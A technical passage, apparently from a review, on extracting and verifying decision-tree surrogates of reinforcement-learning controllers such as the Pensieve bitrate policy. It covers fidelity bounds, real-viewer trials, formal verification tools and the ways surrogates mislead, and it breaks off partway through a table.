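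The way Trustee splits its data can also make a policy's tree look more faithful than it is. Two consecutive states in a Pensieve session share seven of their eight throughput measurements and often have similar buffer levels. Trustee assigns rows to the training and test parts at random, so similar states from one session can end up in both. With the recommended settings, a given round trains on about 21% of all rows, so the chance that it trains on at least one of a test state's two immediate neighbours is about 1 − 0.79², or 38%. For the four nearest neighbours, the chance is 61%. A fairer test would set aside whole sessions, or better still whole recordings of connections, before the first round.

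Trustee's sampling and pruning can lose the few states in which the buffer is nearly empty and a wrong choice would badly hurt playback, just as they can lose rare attacks. Balancing the classes helps with attacks, but balancing the bitrates would not solve this problem, since Pensieve may pick 300 kbps both when the buffer is nearly empty and when the connection is always slow.

The function that returns Pensieve's choice also discards the probabilities that Pensieve computes for the six bitrates, because a classification tree learns from a single label. If that label is the most probable bitrate, a bitrate with a probability of 0.35 gets the same label as it would with 0.95. Trustee also accepts models with numerical outputs, so an analyst who wants to know why Pensieve avoids 2,850 kbps could instead extract a regression tree for the probability of that bitrate.

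The trust report's check for spurious correlations also needs changing, because it relies on the accuracy of a model retrained without a feature. A bitrate controller has no correct labels to measure accuracy against, so the expert would have to compare returns. Retraining also produces a new policy with its own state distribution, so the trees extracted from the original and retrained policies would describe different sets of states. Even a large drop in return would not prove that the original policy used the feature well. The last bitrate, for example, directly affects the QoE score, so any controller without it would be at a disadvantage.

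Trustee is the better choice for an operator who wants to know what Pensieve does in the situations it normally encounters, because it selects trees for fidelity in those situations and offers some protection against an untypical tree. Metis is better suited to finding a tree that can replace Pensieve, because it collects states away from Pensieve's usual path and takes into account how serious mistakes are. Trustee did better as a replacement in Jacobs's link test, but that test is too limited to outweigh the difference in method.

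An operator with a simulator could combine Trustee with DAgger, because Trustee accepts datasets other than the original one. After a first run of Trustee, a round of DAgger would add the states that the tree reaches when it is in control. A second run of Trustee on the enlarged dataset would then cover some of the situations that the tree's mistakes create, without changing Trustee's code. However, the combined fidelity would describe a mixture of two state distributions, so the operator should measure fidelity separately for states from Pensieve's sessions and states from the tree's.

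### Pensieve with real viewers

A large experiment that did not involve Trustee provides evidence on the suspected fault. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) describes Puffer, a free website that streams live television and randomly assigns each session to one of several bitrate controllers. Viewers do not know which one they have. The main trial ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, totaling 13.1 years of video.

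Pensieve had four competitors. BBA is a simple rule based on the buffer. MPC-HM predicts throughput from the last five measurements and plans several chunks ahead, and RobustMPC-HM is a more cautious version. Fugu plans in the same way but uses a neural network, trained on Puffer's own data, to predict how long each chunk will take to arrive. Yan and colleagues measured picture quality by SSIM, which compares the compressed picture with the original:

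| Controller | Time stalled | Average SSIM (dB) | Variation in SSIM (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 |
| MPC-HM | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 |

Pensieve stalled slightly less than BBA but had lower picture quality. The difference in stalling could be due to chance, since the 95% margins of error for the controllers' stall times were 13% to 21% of the values. Pensieve therefore showed no clear overall advantage over a simple rule, in contrast to the lead of 12% to 25% that Mao and colleagues had reported. Yan and colleagues also cite a trial of 30 million streams at Facebook, in which a similar controller produced no detectable change in stalling.

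These results fit the suspicion that Pensieve meets unfamiliar inputs outside its training environment, but they may also have other causes. Yan and colleagues could not make Pensieve optimise SSIM, so it still maximised bitrate while they judged it by picture quality. BBA chose the version with the highest SSIM that its size limit allowed. This difference probably explains part of Pensieve's lower quality.

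The trial also used a different Pensieve network from the one Jacobs studied. Yan and colleagues asked Pensieve's developers for advice, trained six new networks on Norwegian mobile and American broadband recordings, and kept the one that did best in manual tests on a few real networks. Puffer's videos were split into chunks of about two seconds, each available in ten versions from roughly 200 to 5,500 kbps, and the buffer could hold at most 15 seconds. The trial therefore tested Pensieve's training method under new conditions, and its results provide little evidence about particular branches of Jacobs's tree.

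More representative recordings may not be enough to close the gap. Yan and colleagues retrained one algorithm on throughput recordings from Puffer, and it performed about the same on Puffer as before. This was presumably Pensieve, the only one of the five that had learned from throughput recordings. They argue that replaying recorded throughput does not reproduce a real connection. For example, measured throughput depends partly on chunk size, so a controller that switches to larger chunks can change the throughput it measures, but recorded throughput stays the same whatever chunks the controller chooses.

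A trust report would probably not reveal such a fault. It plots the values of each feature separately, and every throughput value in the simulator could also be common on real connections. The difference would lie in how the next state depends on the chosen bitrate. To find it, an analyst would have to compare sequences of states and actions from the simulator with those from real sessions.

In their later editorial, Willinger and colleagues are more confident about Pensieve than this evidence supports. They write that they can pinpoint the underspecification problem in each of their nine models. They cite earlier publications for the details, but in the 2022 paper Pensieve's problem was only a "potential" one. They also write that all nine models had F1-scores close to 1, which cannot describe Pensieve's performance because Mao and colleagues judged it by QoE.

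Puffer's public data could support a more direct test. The data include each chunk's size and delivery time, the buffer level and the controller in use. An analyst could use them to reconstruct most of the states that Pensieve encountered with real viewers, then compare these with the states from its training simulator. The analyst could also run the Puffer version of Pensieve and a tree extracted from it on the real states. If the two agreed much less often there than on simulated states, the tree would not be a reliable guide to Pensieve's behaviour in use. States close to a stall would need separate analysis, because only 4% of the streams in the trial stalled and an average over all states would hardly reflect them.

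## What can be proved about a surrogate

An operator who has extracted a tree from Pensieve might want to make any of these claims:

- The tree matches Pensieve. A random sample of test states can support this, with a margin of error, for states from the same source.
- The tree has a certain property, for example that it never picks 4,300 kbps with less than five seconds in the buffer. A program can prove this by checking the whole tree.
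- Pensieve has that property. This requires a proof about the network itself, or a proof that the network and the tree make the same choices wherever the property matters.

Trustee provides evidence only that a tree matches its teacher. Jacobs and colleagues do not claim to have proved that its trees are not misleading, and its agreement measure compares the trees only with one another. VIPER's training guarantee and PiTree's error bound do not provide such a proof either, because both rely on conditions that decision trees do not meet.

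### How far to trust a fidelity score

Suppose a tree and its teacher choose the same action in 19,800 of 20,000 test states, so the observed fidelity is 0.99. The true fidelity, p, is the share of matches among all the states the same source could produce. It may be lower than 0.99 if the sample happened to contain too few difficult states. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the probability that the observed fidelity exceeds p by a given amount.

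Count each match as 1 and each mismatch as 0, and let p̂ be the average over n test states. For any positive number λ, the chance that p̂ exceeds p by at least t satisfies

P(p̂ − p ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λnt) × E[e^(λn(p̂ − p))]

because the quantity inside the expectation is at least e^(λnt) whenever p̂ is that much too high. If the test states are independent, the expectation is a product of n factors, one per state. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8), since a single result can only lie between 0 and 1. The whole bound is then e^(−λnt + nλ²/8). It is smallest at λ = 4t, which gives

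P(p̂ − p ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for t gives a margin of √(ln 20 / 2n). For 20,000 states the margin is 0.0087, so the true fidelity is at least about 0.981 with 95% confidence.

Hoeffding's bound is lower than necessary here because it doesn't account for how little the results vary when almost all of them are matches. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution raises the lower bound to about 0.989. Both bounds assume that the analyst chose the tree before looking at the test states. If the analyst instead picked the best of 50 trees on those states, the calculation has to allow for any of the 50 scoring well by luck. Dividing the 5% chance of error among them raises the margin to √(ln 1000 / 2n), or 0.013, and lowers Hoeffding's bound to 0.977. The formula applies to the share of matching actions but not to the F1-score or R-squared, which Trustee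 uses, because those are not averages of separate results.

The assumption of independence fails when many test states come from the same episode. Consecutive states in a Pensieve session are so similar that a tree that gets one wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. In the extreme case, the tree matches Pensieve on every state in some sessions and on none in others, so the 48 states from one session contain no more information than a single state. At 48 states per video, the 20,000 states would come from about 417 videos. If each video's share of matches counts as one result, n is 417, the margin is 0.06, and the lower bound is only 0.93.

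With a fast simulator, an analyst can avoid this problem by running 20,000 separate sessions and picking one random state from each. The sessions add up to about 1,070 hours of simulated playback, which would take less than two hours to run at the speed Mao and colleagues reported. The connections also have to be independent. If all the sessions replay the same 100 recordings, the bound covers only those recordings, not mobile connections in general.

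The bound also holds only for the state distribution that the analyst sampled. A bound from sessions that Pensieve controlled does not apply to sessions that the tree controls, or to real viewers with different connections. Even within the sampled distribution, a fidelity of 0.981 allows mismatches in 1.9% of states. If the buffer is nearly empty in 1% of states, the tree could disagree with Pensieve in every one of them. An analyst who cares about those states should sample them separately. If 300 independent states with a nearly empty buffer produce no mismatch, the mismatch rate among such states is below 1% with 95% confidence, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05.

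### Why trees are easy to verify

A decision tree divides the state space into boxes, one for each leaf, and picks the same action everywhere in a box. To prove that a tree never picks 4,300 kbps with less than five seconds in the buffer, a program checks whether the path to any leaf labelled 4,300 kbps allows a buffer below five seconds. If no path does, the property holds for every possible state, including states that were never tested. A tree with 200 leaves needs at most 200 checks. In the three-leaf bitrate tree, a reader can verify by eye that a faster connection never leads to a lower bitrate at any given buffer level.

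Properties of whole episodes are harder to prove, because the proof must also cover how the environment responds to each action. Bastani and colleagues proved several such properties for small VIPER trees. In their Toy Pong, the player loses if the paddle misses the ball at the bottom of the screen. A game can last forever, so they proved that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies each time the ball returns, so the player never loses.

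The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and the tree's tests compare single features with thresholds, so the claim becomes a long formula made of linear inequalities. Z3, a program that solves such formulas, found a starting state that breaks the claim. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Testing had not revealed this fault, since the 31-node tree had earned the maximum return.

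Bastani and colleagues found two ways to repair it. One was to add a node at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in the states concerned. The other was to lengthen the paddle from 8 to 9 units. With either change, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that the tree never loses.

The proof for cart-pole is more limited. It shows that a tree with a single split keeps the pole up while moving the cart to the right, but it covers only the first ten steps, compared with 200 in the test episodes, and it uses a simplified, linear version of the physics.

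#### Stability and robustness

A controller is *stable* if the system settles at its goal from every starting state in some region around it. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that another cart-pole tree, which had a perfect return, was stable. They could not, because neither the tree nor its neural teacher was stable. The reward only required the pole to stay up, so both could let it sway indefinitely.

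They then fitted a new tree with linear formulas in its leaves to a different teacher, a classical control method that calculates actions from a model of the physics. Close to the goal only one leaf applies, so the policy there is a single formula, which standard tools from control theory can analyze. These tools search for a function that, like energy, is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. A solver found one in 3.9 seconds. It proves, again for an approximation of the physics, that the pole settles if all four state variables start within 0.03 of zero.

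Al-Tamari and Kadour use the word "mathematically" for much weaker evidence. They write that the swings of their pole-balancing tree prove that the pole's angle stays within bounds, but they only observed this in 50 test episodes. If the episodes were independent, 50 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Their numbers also conflict, because they describe swings of about 0.5 radians in either direction, but an episode counts as a failure beyond 0.21 radians.

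*Robustness* means that small changes to a state do not change the action. For a tree, a program can calculate exactly how much the state can change before the action does. It measures the distance from the state to every leaf with a different action and takes the smallest. In the three-leaf tree, a state with 12 seconds of buffer and a throughput of 2.0 Mbps gets 1,200 kbps. The leaf for 300 kbps begins when the buffer is 3 seconds lower, and the leaf for 2,850 kbps begins when throughput is 0.4 Mbps higher, so changing either feature by less than 0.4 does not change the action.

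Bastani and colleagues did this calculation at five random states of Atari Pong. It took just under 2.9 seconds per state for VIPER's 769-node tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the much larger tree from DAgger. They also tested a neural network with Reluplex, a verification tool for networks. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had no answer for the fifth after an hour. The trees were faster to check, but this network was not VIPER's teacher, which played from screen images, so the results don't measure how robust the teacher was.

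### Checking a team of drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* attempts the same kind of proof on a larger scale. Its teachers are neural networks that each steer one drone. A team of drones has up to 200 steps to find three targets on a 20-by-20 grid, and the drones can send each other one of 128 messages.

The trees matched the networks in 97.9% of held-out decisions. With only the raw observations, and no hand-made features such as the distance to the nearest target, fidelity was 78.2%. Lowering the depth limit from 15 to 10 reduced fidelity to 91.2%. Raising it to 20 increased fidelity only to 98.3% and more than doubled the size of the trees, from 1,800 inner nodes to about 4,200. Even a tree with a depth of 15 is too large for a person to read, but a program can check it.

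The researchers translated the trees into the input language of PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a random process. They asked it about 18 properties, each with a required probability, and 16 met the requirement for a team of five. To test whether the results also apply to the networks, they simulated 10,000 episodes with the networks in control:

| Event | Required probability | Result from the trees | Networks in simulation |
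|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone violates the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all targets in 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones capture a target together | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

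The researchers acknowledge that their verification figures for the trees are not guaranteed upper limits. A model of all five drones at once would be too large, so PRISM examines them in pairs, and the collision figure is the sum over all ten pairs. If each pair's figure is right, this sum can overstate the risk but not understate it. But each pair's figure depends on a statistical model of the other drones' behavior, estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. PRISM's version of a tree also deviates from the tree at random, more often in leaves that matched the network less well.

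They underestimate the possible error in one place. They put the error for each pair of drones at up to 0.08 percentage points. A team of seven has 21 pairs, so the errors could add up to 1.68 points. Added to the calculated risk of 0.41%, that gives a collision risk of up to 2.09%, although they describe it as well below 1%. The total also exceeds 1% for five drones, at 0.3% plus 0.8 points, or 1.1%.

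Two of the 18 results also contradict each other. The paper reports that "the team captures at least three targets" meets its 70% requirement, but gives "the team captures all targets in 200 steps" a probability of 43.8%. There are only three targets and an episode lasts at most 200 steps, so the two events are the same. At least one of the results or definitions must be wrong.

### When a proof about the tree covers the network

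A proof about a tree applies in practice if the tree replaces the network. Bastani and colleagues intended their Pong tree to play in place of the network, so they could repair it by adding a node without needing to know whether the network would have lost the game.

If the network stays in control, a proof or counterexample found for the tree may not apply to it. The starting position that defeated the Pong tree did not defeat the network, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not know whether other positions would. The network may also have faults that the tree does not reproduce.

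High fidelity allows a weaker conclusion. As long as the tree and the network choose the same actions, they produce the same episodes. If they disagree in a share ε of the network's states, and an episode has H decisions, the chance of at least one disagreement in an episode is at most Hε. The probability of an accident therefore satisfies

p_network ≤ p_tree + Hε

For the drones, H is 200 and ε is 0.021, so Hε is 4.2. This makes the bound useless, as the paper admits, because no probability can exceed 1. The correct bound is even looser, because any of the five drones can be the first to deviate, so Hε should be multiplied by five. Even for a single drone, guaranteeing 1% would require the Hε added to the tree's 0.3% to be at most 0.007, so the tree could disagree with the network in only about one of every 28,600 decisions.

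The simulations of the networks are much better evidence. A collision rate of 0.2% means about 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the true rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This is a statistical result for one simulator and one way of choosing starting positions, not a proof, but it concerns the networks themselves and does not depend on the trees.

A proof about the tree holds in full for the network if both choose the same action in every state the tree can reach. They then take the same action in the starting state, which leads to the same next state, where they again take the same action, and so on. Agreement on a sample of states is not enough for this argument. In practice, a small tree will rarely match a network over a large region, because it can only approximate the network's sloping decision boundaries with steps.

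### Verifying the network directly

Many network controllers are small enough that a proof may not need a surrogate. Pensieve has 384 neurons, and Aurora, a congestion controller that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet, has 48. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) points out that existing verification tools can handle networks of this size, since their upper limit is tens of thousands of neurons. The paper's tool, whiRL, checks the network itself.

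The user describes a range of inputs and an unwanted output, such as the highest bitrate when the buffer is empty. A solver then either finds an input in that range that produces the output or proves that there is none. This is possible because the neurons concerned output max(0, x), which is either zero or x itself. For any given combination of neurons that output zero, the network is a set of linear formulas. The number of combinations can double with every additional neuron, although solvers can rule out most of them early.

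To examine a series of decisions, whiRL links copies of the network so that the output of each copy feeds into the inputs of the next. A full 48-chunk Pensieve session would need 48 copies, with 18,432 neurons in total. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore check short series first and lengthen them as computing time permits. This can find faults, but it misses any that take more steps to develop than the longest series checked.

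The user also has to specify how the environment can respond. If the exact response is too complicated to describe, whiRL allows more responses than could really happen. A proof remains valid because it still covers the real responses, but a fault that whiRL finds may depend on a response that never occurs.

Eliyahu and colleagues proved some requirements for Pensieve, Aurora and a job scheduler called DeepRM, and found violations of others. They caution that they tested modified versions of these systems. For example, whiRL can handle only a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, but Pensieve's network outputs a probability for each action.

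*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) describes a second version of whiRL that can also prove properties of sessions of any length. For example, to prove that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if the connection stays excellent, the tool searches for k consecutive steps, starting from any state, in which the connection is excellent and Aurora never raises the rate. If no such sequence exists, Aurora must raise the rate at least once in every k steps while the connection stays excellent, however long the session lasts. If one exists, it may start from a state that never occurs, so the tool tries again with a larger k. The first version could prove hardly anything of practical importance without strong assumptions, such as that a session ends after very few steps. With the second, Amir and colleagues proved various properties of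 the same three systems.

Both versions compare the network's output with an action that the user names in advance. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) instead check how the network's choice changes when the state changes, whatever that choice is. Their tool, diffRL, gives one copy of the network a state and a second copy a slightly altered state. One requirement for Pensieve is that a higher measured throughput should not lower the bitrate by more than a set number of levels. If the limit is one level, ten pairs of choices violate it, such as 1,200 kbps before the change and 300 kbps after. For each pair, a solver has ten minutes to find states that produce it or prove that none exist. The requirement holds only if all ten pairs are impossible.

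Zangooei and colleagues applied diffRL to Pensieve, Aurora and a controller for wireless networks. They report that it can find faults that matter in practice and are hard to spot, but that the solvers have limits. The faults it finds can also be unrealistic. For example, the requirement for Pensieve raises the measured throughput but leaves the download time and the last bitrate unchanged. Since throughput and download time are linked, a large change to only one of them produces a state that could hardly occur. The user can exclude such states by adding constraints.

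Direct verification can also test an explanation. Take the rule "if the buffer is at most 9 seconds, choose 300 kbps". For each of the other five bitrates, a solver could search for a state with a buffer that short in which Pensieve prefers that bitrate to 300 kbps. Any such state is a counterexample to the rule. If there are none, the rule holds across the whole range of inputs, including states in which features that normally go together take unrelated values. That proof would answer Rudin's objection for this rule, because it would show that no other feature can change Pensieve's choice while the buffer is short. Pensieve's 200-leaf tree matches the network in only 84.3% of decisions, so many of its rules would fail, but an analyst could narrow a rule's conditions until it passes.

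## Where surrogates of sequential decisions fail

A surrogate of a sequential policy can fail through compounding errors, in which a tree's own mistakes lead it into unfamiliar states. A tree can also match its teacher in almost every state and still control the system badly, or match it well but leave out what a reader most needs to know.

### High fidelity with a low return

Fidelity counts mistakes, but the return also depends on where they happen. Suppose that a connection delivers a steady 1,000 kbps, and that the teacher picks 300 kbps when the buffer holds at most 9 seconds and 750 kbps otherwise. In a video of 48 four-second chunks, it then picks 300 kbps for the first three chunks and 750 kbps for the other 45. Under the simplest QoE score, the chunks earn 34.65 for quality, and the one change of bitrate costs 0.45, for a total of 34.2. (The wait for the first chunk is the same for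 every controller here, so these sums leave it out.)

Two surrogates copy this teacher, but each sometimes picks 1,850 kbps for one chunk, which then takes 7.4 seconds to download:

- Surrogate A does this at chunk 24, with about 30 seconds in the buffer. Playback continues without a stall. The chunk earns 1.1 more than it would at 750 kbps, but the jump up and back costs 2.2, so the QoE is 33.1.
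- Surrogate B does this at chunk 2, when the buffer holds only the four seconds of the first chunk. Playback stalls for 3.4 seconds, which costs 14.6. With the changes of quality and a slower start, the QoE is 17.6.

If each surrogate makes its mistake in 48 of every 100 sessions, it disagrees with the teacher on 48 of 4,800 decisions. Both therefore have a fidelity of 0.99, but the average QoE is 33.7 for A and 26.2 for B.

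The difference shows up in VIPER's loss, which is 1.1 for A's mistake and 16.6 for B's. An analyst with a simulator can also run both surrogates and compare their returns.

Experimental results are mixed on how well fidelity predicts return. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) compared plain and soft trees with the networks they copied. On two simple tasks, it measured accuracy as the share of states on an evenly spaced grid where tree and network choose the same action. It also measured a value error, the root-mean-square difference between the returns of the two controllers when started from the same states.

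In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Accuracy predicted the return better than the value error did. Plain trees became more accurate with each extra level, and from a depth of seven they matched or slightly beat the network's return of −154, but their value error rose slightly with depth. Although the value error is based on returns, it penalises every difference from the network, so a tree that does better than the network in some state is penalised as much as one that does worse by the same amount.

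On CartPole, the soft trees showed no clear link between return and either measure. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that the grid covered many states that rarely occur, since every episode starts with the cart near the centre and the pole almost upright. A tree can be wrong in such states without affecting its return.

CarRacing is harder because the controller sees only the screen image and has 12 possible actions. Some of the copies were kernel machines, which classify a new input by comparing it with stored examples. Those that matched the network on no more than about 60% of held-out images could hardly drive. Plain trees with at least 16 levels matched the network almost perfectly on single tracks and drove as well as it did. But the held-out images were a random tenth of the frames from the recorded laps, so they looked much like neighbouring frames used in training. The car also always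 started from the same point on a track that the trees had seen in training. These results therefore don't show how the trees would drive on a new track.

### Teachers with memory

*Recurrent* neural networks carry information from one decision to the next, so they can respond differently to the same input depending on what came before. A tree given only the current input can't reproduce this behavior because it always gives the same output for the same input.

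A bitrate controller might become more cautious after a stall. With 12 seconds in the buffer and a throughput of 2,000 kbps, it normally picks 1,850 kbps, but it picks 1,200 kbps if playback has stalled earlier in the session. If 30% of the sessions that reach this state have had a stall, no tree that uses only the current inputs can match the controller there more than 70% of the time, however many leaves it has. The most faithful tree always picks 1,850 kbps in this state, so people reading it can't tell that the controller reacts to stalls.

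Meng and colleagues concede this limit for Metis, giving intrusion detectors with recurrent networks as an example. Pensieve doesn't have this problem because 16 of its 25 inputs describe the last eight downloads.

An analyst can give a surrogate tree similar history features, but a fixed window leaves out whatever happened before it. Eight chunks cover about half a minute of video, so the tree would have no record of a stall three minutes ago. Covering a whole 48-chunk video would take up to 94 numbers, many of them strongly correlated, and CART might then split on the wrong ones. A single feature such as "seconds since the last stall" is much easier to read, but the analyst has to guess that the network tracks stalls.

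Meng and colleagues suggest recurrent decision trees for future work. A leaf of such a tree could, for example, set a marker when playback stalls, and the tree could test that marker at later decisions. Graphs are another option, and Saulières lists nine works that fit them to policies. In a finite-state machine, one kind of graph, the current node serves as the memory. With either a recurrent tree or a graph, a reader has to follow a sequence of decisions to understand a single decision.

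Memory also makes it harder to collect labels. In DAgger, a recurrent teacher can label a state properly only if it has processed the surrogate's whole session up to that point. Trustee queries the teacher on separate rows of a dataset, which would give a recurrent teacher the wrong history or none. An analyst can test whether this matters by giving the teacher the same input after several histories and comparing its outputs.

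### Near-ties that look like firm choices

When the labels keep only the teacher's most probable action, as they can in Trustee, the tree doesn't show where the teacher gave two actions nearly equal probabilities. Suppose a leaf covers 100 states, and in each one the teacher gives 4,300 kbps a probability of 0.51 and 1,850 kbps a probability of 0.49. All 100 labels are 4,300 kbps, so the leaf has a Gini impurity of 0, the same as a leaf where the teacher gives 4,300 kbps a probability of 0.99 in every state.

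Recording actions that the teacher draws at random causes the opposite problem. About half of the labels in this leaf would be 1,850 kbps, and the impurity would be close to 0.5. CART would search for splits that separate the two groups, although no feature distinguishes them. A large tree could contain dozens of rules that describe random draws.

The mix of labels in a leaf is therefore weak evidence of the teacher's confidence. If 60% of the labels are 1,850 kbps and 40% are 4,300 kbps, the teacher may be uncertain in every state that reaches the leaf, or it may be certain in every state and the tree may lack the split that would separate the two groups.

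Hiding a near-tie can also change the system's behavior. On a 3,000 kbps link, a teacher that draws its action from the probabilities above has an average bitrate of about 3,100 kbps, and its buffer shrinks by 0.13 seconds per chunk. If a tree always picks 4,300 kbps in these states, the buffer shrinks by 1.73 seconds per chunk, 13 times as much, until it is low enough for another rule to apply. Near-ties matter for Pensieve, which had low confidence in both of these bitrates when it oscillated between them.

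The usual remedy is to train the surrogate on the teacher's probabilities, called soft labels. Dahlin and colleagues cite Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who argue that soft labels help because they also convey how likely the other answers are. The regression tree suggested earlier for the probability of one bitrate could instead predict the probabilities of all six, and the leaf in the example would then show 0.51 and 0.49. But the tree needs more splits, because it must also separate near-ties from firm choices where the preferred action is the same.

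Soft trees also have a probability for each action in every leaf. Dahlin and colleagues show one for CartPole with eight leaves, of which seven clearly favour one action and the eighth does not. But they trained the tree on the network's chosen actions rather than on soft labels, so the undecided leaf may cover some states where the network clearly prefers one action and others where it clearly prefers the other.

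### The best small tree may not be a copy

An action that is good for a large network can be bad for a small tree, because it may work only if the controller also handles what follows well. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) makes this point about plans with several stages. If later decisions must follow a tree, the earlier action that was best without this restriction may no longer be best, so there is no reason to fit a tree to it.

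*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) introduces a task that shows the effect. In PotholeWorld, a car travels 50 units along a three-lane road and earns one point per unit, or 10% less in the first lane. The other two lanes have potholes, one every 1.5 units on average, and hitting one subtracts 5 points. A policy with access to all the pothole positions can avoid them by switching between these two lanes and earn close to 50 points, so it doesn't need the first lane.

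A small tree has too few splits to account for about 33 potholes. A single-leaf tree that always takes the second lane hits about 17 of them and scores roughly −33 points. It would score 45 in the first lane, but it cannot learn this from a teacher that never drives there. In the experiments, VIPER's trees still imitated the teacher and performed poorly when they had to be shallow. Pruning would not help either, because Topin and colleagues designed the task so that pruning the best large tree cannot produce the best small one.

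#### Training a tree directly

Their own method, CUSTARD, trains a tree by reinforcement learning without a teacher. It changes the task so that the policy cannot see the features at first and knows only the range of each one. At every step, the policy can do one of two things:

- It can ask whether a feature is above some value. The answer narrows the known range, and the question costs a small penalty.
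- It can take an ordinary action, such as choosing a lane. The ranges then go back to their full width for the next decision.

A neural network can learn this policy, but its decisions always form a tree because its only input is the ranges. Every question is a split and every ordinary action is a leaf. Starting with the full ranges and following both answers to each question produces the whole tree. The tree describes the learned policy exactly, so there is no need to measure its fidelity.

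Without a depth limit, VIPER earned 46.3 points in PotholeWorld. One version of CUSTARD earned 49.2 with trees about ten levels deep. Another earned 45.4 with trees that averaged only one level, which suggests that it stayed in the first lane almost all the time.

In a second task, making an item out of other items, VIPER and CUSTARD did about equally well, but VIPER's trees were about six levels deep and CUSTARD's about four. Topin and colleagues attribute the difference to VIPER copying needless complications in the teacher's policy. Copying them is a drawback if the tree is to be used as a controller, but somebody who wants to know what the teacher does may want to see them.

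#### Calculating the best tree

For small problems, a computer can find the best tree of a given size. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer do this for tasks where they know every state, every reward and every transition probability. Let x(s, a) stand for how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The program maximises

Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

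where R(s, a) is the expected reward. One set of constraints makes the frequencies consistent with the way the environment moves between states. Another sets x(s, a) to zero unless the tree picks a in s. A solver then searches for the best tree while also lowering an upper limit on what any tree of that size could achieve. When the two meet, it has proved that the tree is optimal.

States that the tree never reaches have a frequency of zero, so splitting on them does not improve the program's solution. VIPER can waste splits on such states. In the frozen lake task, a character must cross slippery ice without falling into holes, and each move may send it sideways. On a 12 × 12 grid, VIPER used some of its leaves for the right side, which its teacher often visited but its tree did not, leaving too few to avoid the holes on the left. This may be partly because VIPER's data still include the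 first round, when the teacher was in control.

Vos and Verwer compared the two methods on 13 tasks, with trees of at most eight leaves and two hours of computing time. On their scale, 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 that of the best policy of any size. These are six of the results:

| Task | States | VIPER | Optimised tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
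| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Vos and Verwer count 11 wins out of 13 for their method, but three of these are ties. The gaps also have causes other than imitation. In the XOR task, the right action depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. Neither condition alone helps predict the action, so a greedy algorithm like CART struggles to find the right first split whether or not it is imitating a teacher.

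The program dtcontrol copies the best policy exactly and lets the tree grow as large as necessary. In a robot navigation task, its tree had 68 splits. An optimised tree with seven splits had the same return but did not reproduce the policy.

The calculation does not scale to large problems. Within two hours, the solver proved its tree optimal in seven of the 13 tasks. In tic-tac-toe, the largest task, its tree was still much worse than VIPER's. The ventilator paper notes that the problem is NP-hard even with a single decision, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Pensieve is too large to solve this way, because rounding each of its 25 inputs to ten levels would give up to 10²⁵ states.

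#### When the copy beats its teacher

Unlike a directly trained tree, a surrogate is meant to explain a network, so outperforming its teacher, as the LunarLander tree did, makes it a worse explanation. The differences between the two are then improvements on balance, and they tend to occur where the teacher makes mistakes. An analyst who reads the surrogate to look for the teacher's faults will miss those mistakes.

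Pensieve on the steady 3,000 kbps link is an extreme example. A surrogate with the single rule "choose 2,850 kbps" would avoid the oscillation and control the bitrate better than Pensieve. But its fidelity would be only 0.004, because Pensieve picked that bitrate for 0.4% of chunks.

### Conditions without consequences

A tree shows when a policy takes an action, but not what the action leads to. The rule "if the buffer is at most 9 seconds, choose 300 kbps" might prevent a stall during the next chunk, or it might fill the buffer so that later chunks can have better picture quality. An operator who wants to change the penalty for stalls would need to know which.

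*CrystalBox* (2023) explains decisions through the future returns they are expected to bring. It is meant for *input-driven* systems, in which an outside process, such as the capacity of a connection, affects what happens next. An earlier method split the Q-function into parts for different kinds of reward, but it applies only to Q-learning, which cannot handle continuous actions, and was tested only on grid-world games.

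Pensieve's QoE score is easy to split, since it is already a sum of terms for quality, stalls and changes. Take again the policy that always picks 1,850 kbps, with three seconds in the buffer, a throughput of 2,000 kbps and the last chunk at 1,850 kbps. The table shows the return over two chunks for several choices now, if the policy picks 1,850 kbps next time:

| Choice now (kbps) | Quality | Stalls | Changes | Total |
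|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.15 | 0 | −3.10 | −0.95 |
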